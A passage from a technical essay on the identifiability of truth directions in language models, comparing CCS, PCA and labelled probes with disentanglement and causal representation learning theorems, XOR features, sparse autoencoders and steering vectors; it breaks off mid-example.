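In the fourth experiment, the researchers added no distraction. They compared three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One was plain, one added an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid myths, and one attributed that instruction to a professor. Both forms of the instruction made the probes on Chinchilla more accurate, especially those from PCA and *k*-means, but the differences on the other models were less systematic. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such wording should not matter to a method that detects knowledge, and that nobody has a principled way to choose the best prompt. But the same instruction had earlier improved the answers that language models write, so it may change how the network processes the question as well as which feature a probe picks out.

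### Why CCS behaves like a search for the most prominent feature

The fifth experiment compared the answers of CCS and PCA question by question. If two methods are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the questions. In every case CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent errors would predict. This could happen even if both methods had found truth, since they might fail on the same hard questions. But PCA makes no use of consistency, and an earlier analysis by Scott Emmons, which Farquhar and colleagues cite, had found it 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS in the experiments of Burns and colleagues. Consistency, the central idea of CCS, therefore probably explains little of its success.

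The formula for the final answer accounts for part of the resemblance. The average of *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻) is above 0.5 exactly when *p*(*x*⁺) is greater than *p*(*x*⁻), which means that

*w* · (φ̃(*x*⁺) − φ̃(*x*⁻)) > 0.

Both methods answer a question by projecting the difference between the two halves onto a direction and checking the sign of the result. They differ only in how they choose the direction.

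Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, investigated how CCS makes this choice by training probes on Llama-2-7b with only one of the two loss terms. On five data sets where CCS works well, the confidence term alone gave accuracies between 81 and 100 per cent, but the consistency term alone gave only 60 to 70. One would expect the reverse if CCS worked because truth is consistent. They explain that confident scores require large values of *w* · φ̃(*x*), which, for a given length of *w*, are easiest to get along directions in which the activations vary a lot. The confidence term therefore pulls the probe towards the top principal components.

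Prominence is a useful guide as long as truth is the most prominent difference between the two halves of a pair. Schouten and Bloem found a data set, COPA, in which another difference is more prominent, although no researcher planted it. Each question gives an event and two possible causes or effects, and the more likely one is correct. In one question, a host serves dinner to his guests, and the options are that they went hungry or that they were gracious. The options differ in plausibility, but often also in how pleasant they are, and the direction with the strongest contrast followed pleasantness. CCS averaged 59 per cent accuracy, with occasional probes reaching 68. The second strongest direction predicted the correct answers with 70 per cent accuracy, so truth was available in the activations, but CCS usually found something else.

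### How many probes look like truth

Burns had hoped that truth would be one of only a few features with this kind of consistency, so that a little extra information would be enough to identify it. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested this by running CCS repeatedly, with each new probe perpendicular to all the earlier ones. With one probe for all data sets, accuracy on UnifiedQA fell from 92 to 91 per cent after the first step and declined only slightly over 20 rounds. At least 20 perpendicular directions therefore looked about equally good, and many of their combinations were also good candidates.

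In a reply to Roger's post, however, Burns wrote that he would regard the twenty directions as equivalent if they sorted statements into true and false in roughly the same way. In identifiability terms, differences in direction would then be harmless, because the target is the answers. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the directions agree, because two probes that are each right 91 per cent of the time could disagree on up to 18 per cent of the questions.

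Roger also removed a single direction from the activations, the one from the average false statement to the average true one. Both CCS and probes trained with labels then did no better than guessing, which suggests that the 20 probes all relied on that difference but does not prove that they found the same feature. A comment on Roger's post described a small simulation in which two separate features both predicted truth, and removing the difference between the averages made both useless to a linear probe.

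Some of Roger's other results favour CCS. A single probe trained on all the data sets was about as accurate as separate probes for each, so the method was not just finding a different trick for each task. But untrained random probes averaged 75 per cent accuracy on some easy data sets, partly because the usual evaluation scores a probe on the better of its two readings. Accuracy should therefore be compared with this higher baseline instead of 50 per cent.

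The scores also did not behave like probabilities of truth. On new questions, the loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss from giving every text a score of 0.4. Many probes gave very high scores to both halves of a pair, or very low scores to both. Such a probe can still answer correctly, because its answer depends only on which score is higher. Scores of 0.99 for "Yes" and 0.90 for "No" have a loss of about 1.6 but still produce the answer "Yes". High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found a feature with the logical structure of truth.

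Probes trained with labels can also learn features other than truth, as the probes that misread negated sentences about cities showed. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) trained small neural networks, not just linear probes, on LLaMA 30b's activations for labelled statements. The probes were 81 to 83 per cent accurate on scientific facts, a topic they had not seen in training, but only 37 to 41 per cent accurate on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only between 53 and 60 per cent. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann also found that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee success.

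Later detectors handle some of these cases better. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) worked on the problem with negation and reported 94 per cent accuracy in separating simple true and false statements. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines failures that involve role play and spurious correlations.

### The two proofs compared

The CCS theorems work by relabelling a list of questions. They assume nothing about where the questions come from and need no probability distribution, so they hold for a list of any length. The rival labelling can have any proportion of "Yes" answers, and even a probe that answers "Yes" to every question gets a perfect score. The construction that Locatello and colleagues use could never produce such a rival, because it must give the mixed factors exactly the same distribution as the original ones. Their proof therefore has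 to convert the factors to Gaussian variables and back, whereas the first CCS theorem can be proved in three lines.

A more important difference is that the disentanglement proof rules out more methods than the CCS proof does. The two models in the disentanglement proof produce the same distribution of pictures, so no method that sees only pictures can tell them apart. The CCS proof keeps only the loss the same, and the loss ignores almost everything about the activations. One labelling might follow a wide gap between two clusters of activations, while another with the same loss cuts across both clusters at random. The CCS theorems show that the loss cannot distinguish these labellings, but a different method could still use the activations to prefer the first without any labels.

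Two cases are enough to show that neither result implies the other, one in which the factors can be recovered but CCS does not determine the right answers, and one in which the reverse is true. For the first, take the earlier example of cats and dogs on dark or light backgrounds, in which an observer could recover both factors. Suppose a researcher asks "Is this a cat?" about each picture and applies the CCS loss to the answers. There are 16 ways to assign "Yes" or "No" to the four kinds of picture, and each can get a loss of zero, including those that sort the pictures by background instead of by animal. The CCS loss therefore does not pick out the right answers, even though the factors are identifiable.

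For the second case, suppose a network's activations at the end of each answer consist of a single number, 1 if the answer is true and −1 if it is false. If each answer is correct for some of the questions, a linear probe with a nonzero weight can only give the correct answers or their exact opposites. CCS would then find truth, but would not determine which of the two outputs means "true". The questions could still be about pictures of squares whose position and size vary continuously, and nobody could recover those two factors from the pictures alone without further assumptions. A proof that latent factors are unidentifiable therefore does not establish that truth is unidentifiable.

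In both proofs, the target satisfies the criterion, but so do other things. The criterion for latent factors is that they are independent and reproduce the data, while the criterion for truth is that the two halves of a pair get opposite and confident scores. The criterion for truth is much weaker, and researchers can strengthen it without labels by adding more of the logic that truth obeys. For instance, they could require that the answer to "A and B" is "Yes" only when both parts get a "Yes". This would exclude the random words, since the word after a combined statement is unrelated to the words after its parts. It might not exclude Alice's opinions, because someone who believes A and believes B usually believes "A and B".

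## How limits on the allowed functions change the result

Both impossibility proofs allow rival solutions to use any function, so limiting the allowed functions can rule out rivals. Some limits make latent factors fully identifiable. In the search for truth, researchers usually require the probe to be linear. The effect of this limit depends on how many questions the researcher asks and what the network represents.

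### Linear mixtures

The simplest limit allows only functions that make each observed number a weighted sum of the latent factors. Suppose two independent factors, *s*₁ and *s*₂, are uniform between −1 and 1, and an observer sees two such sums without knowing the weights. The pairs (*s*₁, *s*₂) fill a square, and the sums fill a parallelogram. The observer can stretch the data until the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which turns the parallelogram back into a square. But this square may be tilted, and the observer can't determine the tilt from correlations.

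Two Gaussian factors would form a round cloud that looks the same at every angle, but two uniform factors form a square, so any tilt is visible. At 45 degrees the square becomes a diamond whose coordinates are not independent, as in the example of position and size. They become independent only when the observer turns the square until its sides are parallel to the axes.

If the mixture is linear and invertible and at most one of the independent factors is Gaussian, the factors are identifiable up to order and scale. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022) restate this general theorem, which goes back to Pierre Comon, in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*. The order of the factors remains arbitrary, and their scale remains unknown because doubling a factor and halving its weights leaves the data unchanged. One Gaussian factor does no harm because it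 takes at least two to form a rotationally symmetric distribution, from which the original directions can't be recovered.

In practice, an algorithm can look for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian (least like a bell curve), since mixing independent variables tends to make them more Gaussian. Excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, is 0 for a Gaussian variable and −1.2 for a uniform one. It is −0.6 for the 45-degree mixture, so searching for the directions where it is furthest from 0 recovers the original factors.

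### Curved decoders

Few decoders are linear, so researchers have looked for larger classes of functions that still exclude the rivals. Most of these classes limit the Jacobian, which records how much a small change in each factor changes each observed number. The table lists the results that Buchholz and colleagues prove or report for independent factors.

| Allowed decoders | What small changes in the factors preserve | Are the factors identifiable? |
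|---|---|---|
| Local isometries | Lengths and angles | Yes |
| Conformal maps | Angles | Yes, under mild conditions on the distributions |
| Orthogonal coordinate transformations | Right angles between the effects of different factors | Locally; the full question was open in 2022 |
| Volume-preserving maps | Volumes | No, not even locally |

A local isometry bends without stretching, like a sheet of paper rolled into a scroll. Horan and colleagues proved the result for this class of functions in 2021. Hyvärinen and colleagues use a nineteenth-century theorem by Liouville to show that the result adds nothing to the linear case when there are as many observed numbers as factors, because a local isometry can then only rotate, reflect and shift the data. The sheet can curl only because it has a third dimension to curl into. Images have far more pixels than factors, so for them the result does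 cover curved decoders.

Conformal maps may also enlarge or shrink small regions, but only by the same amount in every direction. Buchholz and colleagues prove that, when there are three or more factors, they are identifiable up to order, sign, a shift and a common scale, again with at most one Gaussian. For two factors, their proof covers those that lie in bounded intervals and have densities there that neither reach zero nor grow without limit. Orthogonal coordinate transformations are more flexible because they can stretch each factor by a different amount. For this class they prove only local identifiability, which means roughly that no gradual deformation can turn the true solution into a rival.

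The drawing program from the earlier example belongs to this last class if we blur the edges of the square slightly so that pixels change smoothly. Moving the square right brightens pixels at its right edge and darkens those at its left edge. Enlarging it brightens pixels at all four edges. If we multiply the two changes pixel by pixel and add up the products, the left and right edges cancel out, so the effects of position and size are orthogonal. The effects of the rival factors are not orthogonal at position 0.9 and size 0.5, because raising either one enlarges the square. Both changes therefore brighten the top and bottom edges, which gives positive products that the other two edges don't cancel. An observer who knows that the true factors have orthogonal effects can reject this rival pair, although other rivals might remain.

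Even a limit that sounds restrictive, such as requiring the decoder to preserve volume, can leave the whole problem in place. The function *f* that mixes position and size preserves area, so if the original decoder maps two factors to two observed numbers and also preserves area, the rival decoder does too.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) claims a more complete result. It reduces the nonlinear problem to the linear one when the decoder's Jacobian satisfies an orthogonality condition, except, as usual, when two or more factors are Gaussian. The paper presents this as a challenge to the impossibility result, but that overstates the conflict, because Locatello and colleagues proved their theorem for arbitrary generative models, and a condition on the decoder is one of the inductive biases they said were necessary.

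Another option is to recover only a coarse value for each factor. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (2023) does this for any smooth decoder with a smooth inverse. It doesn't require independent factors, but it assumes that the density of the factors has sudden jumps. For example, squares of every size might be much more common to the left of a certain line than to its right. A smooth decoder cannot remove such a jump, so the observer can find the line in the data and tell which side each square is on. This doesn't contradict the disentanglement theorem, because when the density has jumps, the mixing function in the proof has kinks and the rival decoder is no longer smooth.

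### Limits on what each factor changes

The results for isometries and conformal maps still assume that the factors are statistically independent. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) drops this assumption and defines factors by how they act on the data. In its simplest condition, different factors change different pixels, for example the colour of a bird's head and the colour of its wings. Suppose also that no factor splits further into parts with separate pixels. Then any representation whose coordinates also act on separate pixels recovers the true factors, up to order and a rescaling of each, however the factors are correlated.

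Two weaker conditions let the factors' pixels overlap. The first requires, along with some technical assumptions, that no factor's pixels all lie among those of another. The second, a "sparsity gap", requires that the number of pixels each factor changes, summed over all factors, be strictly smaller for the true factors than for any way of mixing them. When each factor is a single number, this holds, for instance, if each factor shares less than half of its pixels with the others.

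The moving square fails all three conditions. Moving it changes pixels at two edges and enlarging it changes pixels at four, for a total of six, and every pixel that changes with position also changes with size. Replacing size with a factor that enlarges the square while its left edge stays in place lowers the total to five, because that factor changes only three edges. An observer who preferred the sparsest description would choose the wrong factors, even though orthogonality favours position and size over the rivals from the proof. Which limit helps depends on the process that made the data, and the data alone may not show which limit is appropriate.

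### Concept directions in a trained network

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, come closest to joining the two problems. They start from a trained image network, as research on truth directions starts from a trained language model, and look for directions in its activations that match the latent factors of the images. They assume the activations are *e* = *Dz*, where *z* contains the factors and *D* is an unknown invertible matrix. Under this assumption, the network has already undone the nonlinear part of the decoder, and only a linear mixture of the factors remains.

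Comon's theorem then applies, so if the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, linear ICA finds their directions. This includes yes-or-no factors, which resolves an ambiguity in the earlier example of cats and dogs on dark or light backgrounds. When both properties were evenly balanced, an observer could not distinguish animal and background from the mixed property shared by cats on dark backgrounds and dogs on light ones. If a network represents the pictures with two activations of the form *Dz*, the four kinds of picture lie at the corners of a parallelogram. No straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other, so a linear method cannot read the mixed property.

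For correlated factors, Leemann and colleagues use the network's gradients, which show how strongly each pixel affects a direction in the activations. They look either for directions that respond to separate sets of pixels or for directions with orthogonal gradients. The second approach also requires the relative sizes of the gradients to differ between at least two images. Otherwise, a method could divide the sky into left and right halves or into upper and lower halves, and both divisions would satisfy the orthogonality criterion.

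The theory was checked on synthetic images for which everything could be computed exactly. In one set, three bars changed colour and a fourth moved. The search for separate pixels recovered the four factors perfectly, while the search for orthogonal gradients failed. In another set, a single bar changed its colour, width and height in the picture, and the results were reversed, as the theory predicts.

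The choice of assumption also affected the results for a trained classifier of simple three-dimensional scenes. The researchers scored each method from 0 to 1 by how closely each direction matched a single factor. With uncorrelated factors, ICA scored 0.65 and the search for separate pixels scored 0.37. When they correlated the colours of the floor and the background, ICA fell to 0.31 and the search for separate pixels reached 0.39. Neither of these last two scores is high, and the difference between them is modest. In a bird classifier with 512 activations, the researchers also found a direction that ran from black birds to white ones, but they could not check the other directions in the same way because real photographs have no known list of factors.

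These theorems apply only partly to truth in language models. They assume that there are as many factors as activations and that every factor is linear, whereas a language model may represent many more features than it has activations. Truth is also unlikely to be independent of other features, such as what most people believe. The methods for correlated factors rely on pixels, and text has no obvious equivalent, because changing one word of a statement can change its topic, tone and truth together. Still, Leemann and colleagues show that a fixed network with linear features can make a hard problem much easier, and the disentanglement theorem does not account for this.

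### How many labellings a linear probe can produce

We can use some linear algebra to work out when a linear probe can express the rivals that Farquhar and colleagues construct, which they did not do themselves.

Suppose a researcher has *N* contrast pairs and *d* activations for each text. Let *h*_i⁺ and *h*_i⁻ be the activations for the two halves of pair *i*, after the researcher has subtracted the averages. For a given labelling, a loss near zero requires the sum *w* · *h* + *b* to be large and positive for one half of each pair and large and negative for the other. If all 2*N* activation vectors were linearly independent, some *w* would produce any 2*N* sums we liked. Subtracting the averages prevents this, because it makes the *h*_i⁺ add up to zero, and likewise the *h*_i⁻. In each half, the last sum therefore follows from the others, which leaves 2*N* − 2 sums to choose. A linear probe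 can choose them all freely if the vectors have no further linear dependence, which is possible only if

2*N* ≤ *d* + 2.

With *b* set to zero, we can choose sums for the "Yes" texts that are positive where the labelling has "Yes", negative where it has "No", and add up to zero. The sums for the "No" texts are the same numbers with opposite signs. This works for every labelling that contains at least one "Yes" and one "No". For the answers yes, no and yes, the sums could be 5, −10 and 5 for the "Yes" texts and −5, 10 and −5 for the "No" texts. The total loss is then about 0.0001, and scaling up *w* brings it as close to zero as we like.

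The only exceptions are the two labellings that give every question the same answer. To answer "Yes" to everything, a probe would need *w* · (*h*_i⁺ − *h*_i⁻) to be positive for every pair, but these numbers add up to zero. Apart from these two cases, the theorem that every labelling can get a perfect score still holds for small data sets. With 4,096 activations, it covers up to 2,049 pairs. Data sets of this size are common in research on truth directions. One widely used set has 1,500 statements about cities, and researchers have studied it in LLaMA-2-13B, which has 5,120 activations per layer.

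Training may still not find these probes. To fit the results of coin tosses, a probe would probably have to put large weights on directions in which the activations vary little. CCS tends towards prominent directions, so it is unlikely to find such a probe in the 1,000 rounds of training that Farquhar and colleagues used.

With more pairs, the limit on the probe starts to matter. The probe's answer to question *i* depends only on the sign of *w* · *v*_i, where *v*_i = *h*_i⁺ − *h*_i⁻. Let *C*(*N*, *d*) be the largest number of labellings that *N* such differences allow. When we add a question, every labelling of the earlier questions continues with at least one answer to the new one. It continues with both answers only if some *w* that produces it also makes the new sum exactly zero, so that a slight tilt can push the sum either way. The *w* that make the new sum zero form a space with one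 dimension fewer. Therefore

*C*(*N*, *d*) ≤ *C*(*N* − 1, *d*) + *C*(*N* − 1, *d* − 1),

and applying this repeatedly gives

*C*(*N*, *d*) ≤ 2 Σ_{k<d} (*N* − 1 choose *k*).

For three questions and two activations, the bound is 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 of the eight possible labellings. The table gives the results for 4,096 activations.

| Contrast pairs | Possible labellings | Labellings that a linear probe can produce |
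|---|---|---|
| 2,049 | 2²⁰⁴⁹ | All but two, with a loss as close to zero as we like, if there is no further linear dependence |
| 8,192 | 2⁸¹⁹² | At most half |
| 100,000 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ | At most about 2²⁴⁶⁶⁰ |

With 100,000 pairs, the chance that a linear probe can reproduce a series of coin tosses is effectively zero. The number of labellings a linear probe can produce is still enormous, but the bound includes those with a high loss. A low loss on so many pairs is therefore evidence that the probe has found a regularity in the activations.

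A researcher with fewer pairs can get similar evidence by computing the loss on pairs held out from training, which requires no labels. Suppose a probe has merely memorized its training pairs, and its scores on new pairs are confident but unrelated to each other. A quarter of the new pairs then get two high scores, with a loss of 2, and another quarter get two low scores, with a loss of 1. The average loss is 0.75, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by scoring every text 0.5. This test can therefore detect arbitrary labellings even when the training set is too small to exclude them, though it can't detect that a probe has learned a rival feature also present in the new texts, such as the word "Banana".

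### Rivals that a linear probe can still read

To read "Banana" from a contrast pair, a probe has to combine the random word with the answer, and it is not obvious that a linear probe can do this. Let *a* be 1 if the answer is "positive" and 0 if it is "negative", and let *b* be 1 for "Shed" and 0 for "Banana". The probe has to compute the exclusive-or (XOR) of *a* and *b*, so its output must be positive when exactly one of them is 1 and negative otherwise. No weighted sum *ra* + *sb* + *c* can do this. The positive cases require *r* + *c* > 0 and *s* + *c* > 0, so *r* + *s* + 2*c* > 0, but the negative cases require *c* < 0 and *r* + *s* + *c* < 0, so *r* + *s* + 2*c* < 0.

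The probe can succeed if the network has a separate direction for the XOR itself. In an online discussion of the CCS results, Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, suggested that language models have such directions, even when they have no obvious use for them. Subtracting the averages removes the direction for *a* but leaves the one for the XOR. A procedure that removed every XOR with the answer would also remove truth, because truth has the same form in a contrast pair. "The sentiment is positive" is true when the sentiment of the review matches the answer, and matching is the opposite of an XOR.

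Meaningful rivals survive the restriction to linear probes because any yes-or-no property of the questions becomes a rival as soon as the network has one direction for the XOR of that property and the answer. Each property needs only one extra direction, so the network doesn't need room for all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ labellings. The same pattern may also explain the probes that misread negated sentences about cities, since whether a sentence would be true without "not" is the XOR of whether it is true and whether it is negated.

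Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, thought Shah's claim about XORs was clearly wrong and ran experiments to refute it, which he describes in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024). He took the statements about cities and their negations and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then trained linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B's activations at the final full stop. The probes detected with near-perfect accuracy whether a sentence had exactly one of two features, starting with "Alice" or containing "not". When he subtracted the average activation of the negated sentences and that of the other sentences from their respective groups, as CCS does for the two halves of its pairs, probes could no longer detect "not" but could still detect the XOR. Marks concluded that Shah had been right.

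It is uncertain how general this result is. A commenter who tried a similar test on another model, with "Alice" and the sentiment of product reviews, got above 90 per cent accuracy on each property but at most 75 per cent on their XOR. That is weak evidence for an XOR direction. If the properties are balanced and independent, a probe that detects whether at least one of them holds also gets 75 per cent, because it is wrong only in the quarter of cases where both hold. Another commenter pointed out that Marks's training and test sentences were not fully independent. He repeated part of the work with 10,000 texts to address this.

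Marks had a good reason for his doubts. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect *a* on sentences in which *b* is always 0. On these sentences *a* and the XOR are identical, so the probe learns a mixture of both directions. On sentences in which *b* is 1, the XOR is the opposite of *a*. If both directions are equally prominent, their contributions cancel and accuracy falls to 50 per cent. Yet probes often work on new kinds of text. In his experiment, a truth probe that he trained on the "Alice" sentences worked well on the "Bob" sentences.

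The likely explanation is that XORs are less prominent. If the XOR separates the two classes a third as far as *a* does, and the probe weights each direction by how far it separates them, the sum is proportional to 1 + 1/9 in training and 1 − 1/9 on the new sentences, which is still positive. This fits Marks's data, where "not" and "Alice" showed up along the first and third principal components, but their XOR only from the sixth onwards. CCS, however, removes the prominent direction for the answer before searching, and its loss rewards only features that differ between the two halves of a pair. Shah's point therefore matters more for CCS than for ordinary probes, because CCS looks for XORs with the answer.

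Nobody in the discussion established why networks represent these XORs. They could be a by-product of other features, since the XOR of *a* and *b* equals *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, and a network that represents "first name Michael", "last name Jordan" and "Michael Jordan" separately has all three terms. Marks considered something like this the most plausible explanation, but found it odd that it would apply to properties as unrelated as "Alice" and "not". He rejected the idea that XORs arise purely by chance after repeating the test on a copy of the network with shuffled weights. Other participants suggested that the network computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, or that it computes many combinations early on because some may be useful later.

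A network cannot represent all possible combinations of features linearly. One commenter gave a proof that if the XOR of every subset of *n* independent yes-or-no features is linear, the network needs at least about 2^(*n*/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B, with 5,120 dimensions, could do this for no more than 24 features. Marks thought researchers might be able to deal with a limited number of rivals like "true according to Alice", but not with arbitrary logical combinations of features. Shah agreed that the stranger combinations were probably not prominent, but he saw no strong reason to expect unsupervised methods to work better than labels, and preferred contrast pairs with labels.

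XOR directions also bring back the ambiguity that linear features removed in the cats and dogs example. If a network has equally prominent directions for animal, background and their XOR, the four kinds of picture lie at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Any two of the three properties could be the original factors, with the third as their XOR, and the activations would be the same. Comon's theorem no longer applies, because any two of the properties determine the third.

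### Sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the vector has dimensions. Researchers train it without labels and hope that each entry will correspond to one feature. Limiting how many entries are used for each vector can make the features identifiable. Suppose a network has two activations and three features, but only one feature is active in each text. The activation vectors then lie along three lines, which give the directions of the features. If two of the three features were active in every text, the vectors would fill regions of the plane, and the directions would be harder or impossible to recover.

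Identifiability theorems for sparse dictionaries generally assume that at most *k* features are active at once and that any 2*k* entries of the true dictionary are linearly independent. If two different sets of *k* entries produced the same vector, subtracting one sum from the other would give a combination of at most 2*k* entries equal to zero, which the assumption rules out. The data must also contain enough different combinations of features. Matthes and colleagues use a related idea, the sparsity gap, in which they treat the Jacobian as a dictionary and assume that the sparsest version belongs to the true factors. But the sparsity gap limits how many observed numbers each factor changes, not how many features are active at once, so it does not apply directly to sparse autoencoders.

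Even if there is a unique sparsest dictionary, it may not contain the features a researcher wants. In the cats and dogs example, a dictionary with the entries "cat", "dog", "dark" and "light" uses two entries for each picture. A dictionary with the entries "dark cat", "light cat", "dark dog" and "light dog" also has four entries but uses only one for each picture. A preference for sparsity selects the second dictionary, in which no single entry means "cat". A feature for truth could be split in the same way, into one feature for true statements about cities, another for true statements about animals, and so on.

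Trained dictionaries also depend on their random starting points. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose compared sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. In dictionaries of about 131,000 entries trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of the features appeared across seeds. Agreement varied with the design of the autoencoder. The disagreement doesn't prove that the features are unidentifiable, because training may fail to find the sparsest dictionary. Even if every run agreed, the shared entries could still be wrong, with "dark cat" in place of "cat", for example.

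## What access to the network's computation adds

The observer in the disentanglement theorem has only a collection of pictures. Researchers studying a language model with published weights can compute the activations at every layer for any text they choose. They can compute derivatives, which show how much a small change in each activation would change the output. They can also overwrite some activations partway through a run and see what the later layers compute from the new values.

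Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use two iron filings to explain why this matters. The filings look and weigh the same, but only one is magnetised. An observer can't tell them apart by looking and weighing, but can with a magnet.

| Observer | Evidence | What the observer can change | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the disentanglement theorem | Samples of the data | Nothing | The factors and the decoder |
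| In causal representation learning | Samples from several experiments | The factors, often without knowing which one an experiment changes | The factors and the decoder |
| Using CCS | Activations at one layer for contrast pairs | The text | Which feature the probe follows |
| With full access to a network | Weights, activations at every layer and derivatives | The text and any activation | Which function of the activations counts as the model's belief |

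People who use CCS usually have full access too, but the method ignores the weights and never changes the activations.

### The step of the proof that fails

The rival factors in the disentanglement proof cannot be detected because the rival model has a different decoder, which undoes the mixing. We can try the same change on a language model. Let *E* be the layers up to the activations *h* and *D* the layers after them, so that the network computes *D*(*E*(*x*)) for a text *x*. If we mix the activations with an invertible function *f* and replace the later layers with *D* ∘ *f*⁻¹, the output stays the same for every text.

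Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, describe the linear version, in which multiplying the next layer's weights by *A*⁻¹ compensates for multiplying the activations by a matrix *A*. They note that nobody can do this to a frozen model, because it requires new weights. Researchers who have the weights can tell the original network from the altered one, so they can detect the compensation. They still can't observe how people wrote the training texts, however, so access to the network does not make the factors behind those texts identifiable.

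It also remains open which function of the activations counts as belief. Under the general definition of identifiability, a candidate is now a network together with a function *b*(*h*), which is 1 if the network believes the statement and 0 if it doesn't. The evidence determines the network completely, but *b* is not part of the network, so every choice of *b* fits the evidence, and further experiments cannot change that. Researchers need an assumption that connects *b* to the computation, for instance that a belief is a variable the later layers use when the model answers a question. Weights and interventions then become relevant, and we can ask whether they single out one variable.

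### How many interventions identify latent factors

Causal representation learning studies latent factors that influence one another. *Disentangled Representation Learning in Non-Markovian Causal Systems* (Li, Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) gives the example of epilepsy patients whose sleep affects how well a drug works, which affects their seizures, while the doctors see only recordings of brain activity. Since such factors are not independent, researchers in this field often rely on experimental data instead of assuming independence.

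*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of experiment. A soft intervention changes how a factor depends on its causes. A perfect intervention removes that dependence but leaves the factor random, and a do-intervention fixes the factor at a single value. The paper proves that if the influences and the decoder are linear, data from the undisturbed system and from one perfect intervention on each of the *d* factors are enough to identify the factors. The observer does not need to know which factor each intervention changed. If even one factor has no intervention, rivals can fit all the data.

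Their example has two factors. *Z*₂ is random with variance 1, and *Z*₁ = *ε* − *Z*₂, where *ε* is independent noise with variance 1. The observer sees

*X*₁ = −2*Z*₁ + 2*Z*₂ and *X*₂ = 2*Z*₁ − *Z*₂.

Substituting for *Z*₁ gives *X*₁ = −2*ε* + 4*Z*₂ and *X*₂ = 2*ε* − 3*Z*₂. A rival model can therefore have *ε* and *Z*₂ as its factors, with no influence between them. An experiment that lowers the variance of *Z*₂ to 1/4 cannot distinguish the two models, because under both *X*₁ has variance 8, *X*₂ has variance 6.25, and their covariance is −7.

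An experiment on *Z*₁ does let the observer reject the rival model. Suppose the experiment cuts the influence of *Z*₂ on *Z*₁ and leaves both with variance 1. The variance of *X*₁ is then 4 + 4 = 8. In the rival model it would be at least 16, because *Z*₂ alone contributes that much and no change to *ε* can reduce it.

Nonlinear decoders do not reduce the number of experiments needed. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) proves that *d* − 1 single-factor interventions are never enough to identify all *d* factors up to scale in a nonlinear problem. For two factors, *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) shows that one perfect intervention on each is enough, under some further conditions, without assuming a particular form for the decoder. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) explains why one do-intervention per factor may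 not be enough when researchers assume little about the decoder.

Fewer experiments can be enough if each one changes many factors at once, because a different combination of experiments then affects each factor. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) cites a result for linear decoders that requires 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ do-interventions for *n* factors, or 20 for a thousand. It also proves that the same number of perfect interventions may not be enough if they leave the factors random. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) shows that, under its own assumptions about the model, about log *d* experiments are enough even if the observer does not know which factors each one changed.

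All these results assume that someone can intervene on the factors themselves. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) concedes that having an intervention for every factor already amounts to partial knowledge of all of them. Li and colleagues seek only to separate one chosen factor from certain others. This would suit the search for truth, where a probe needs to ignore Alice's opinion but the other features can stay entangled with each other. But their method requires knowing which latent variables influence which, and nobody knows this for the features of a language model.

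### Pushing activations along a chosen direction

The usual way to intervene on a language model is to add a steering vector *v* to its activations *h*, giving *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. Researchers often compute *v* as the difference between the average activations for two sets of prompts, such as polite and rude ones. Adding this vector tends to make the model's replies more polite.

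Adding a vector to a network's activations differs from intervening on a latent factor. In the theorems of causal representation learning, an intervention changes a factor of the process that generated the data, even if nobody knows which one. A researcher who adds a vector chooses a direction in the activations and changes every feature that lies partly along it. If the direction combines truth with politeness, adding the vector changes both. To change only one feature, the researcher would already have to know its direction.

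Changing the text instead of the activations leads to a similar problem. Joshi and colleagues discuss sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. A theorem guarantees that these autoencoders recover the concepts that vary in the data. But if sentiment and topic always change together, the method cannot separate them.

The researcher has a much stronger position than the observer of latent factors because they can change the activations along any direction, by any amount, while keeping the text the same, and record how every later layer responds. Enough of these experiments would show exactly how the later layers respond to the activations, and the weights already contain the same information. But this information doesn't show whether a direction the researcher happened to choose corresponds to one of the network's own variables.

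### A three-dimensional example

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that steering vectors are not identifiable from their effects, because many different vectors have the same effect. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer has three activations (*a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃), and the later layers read them only through the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). They therefore receive two numbers,

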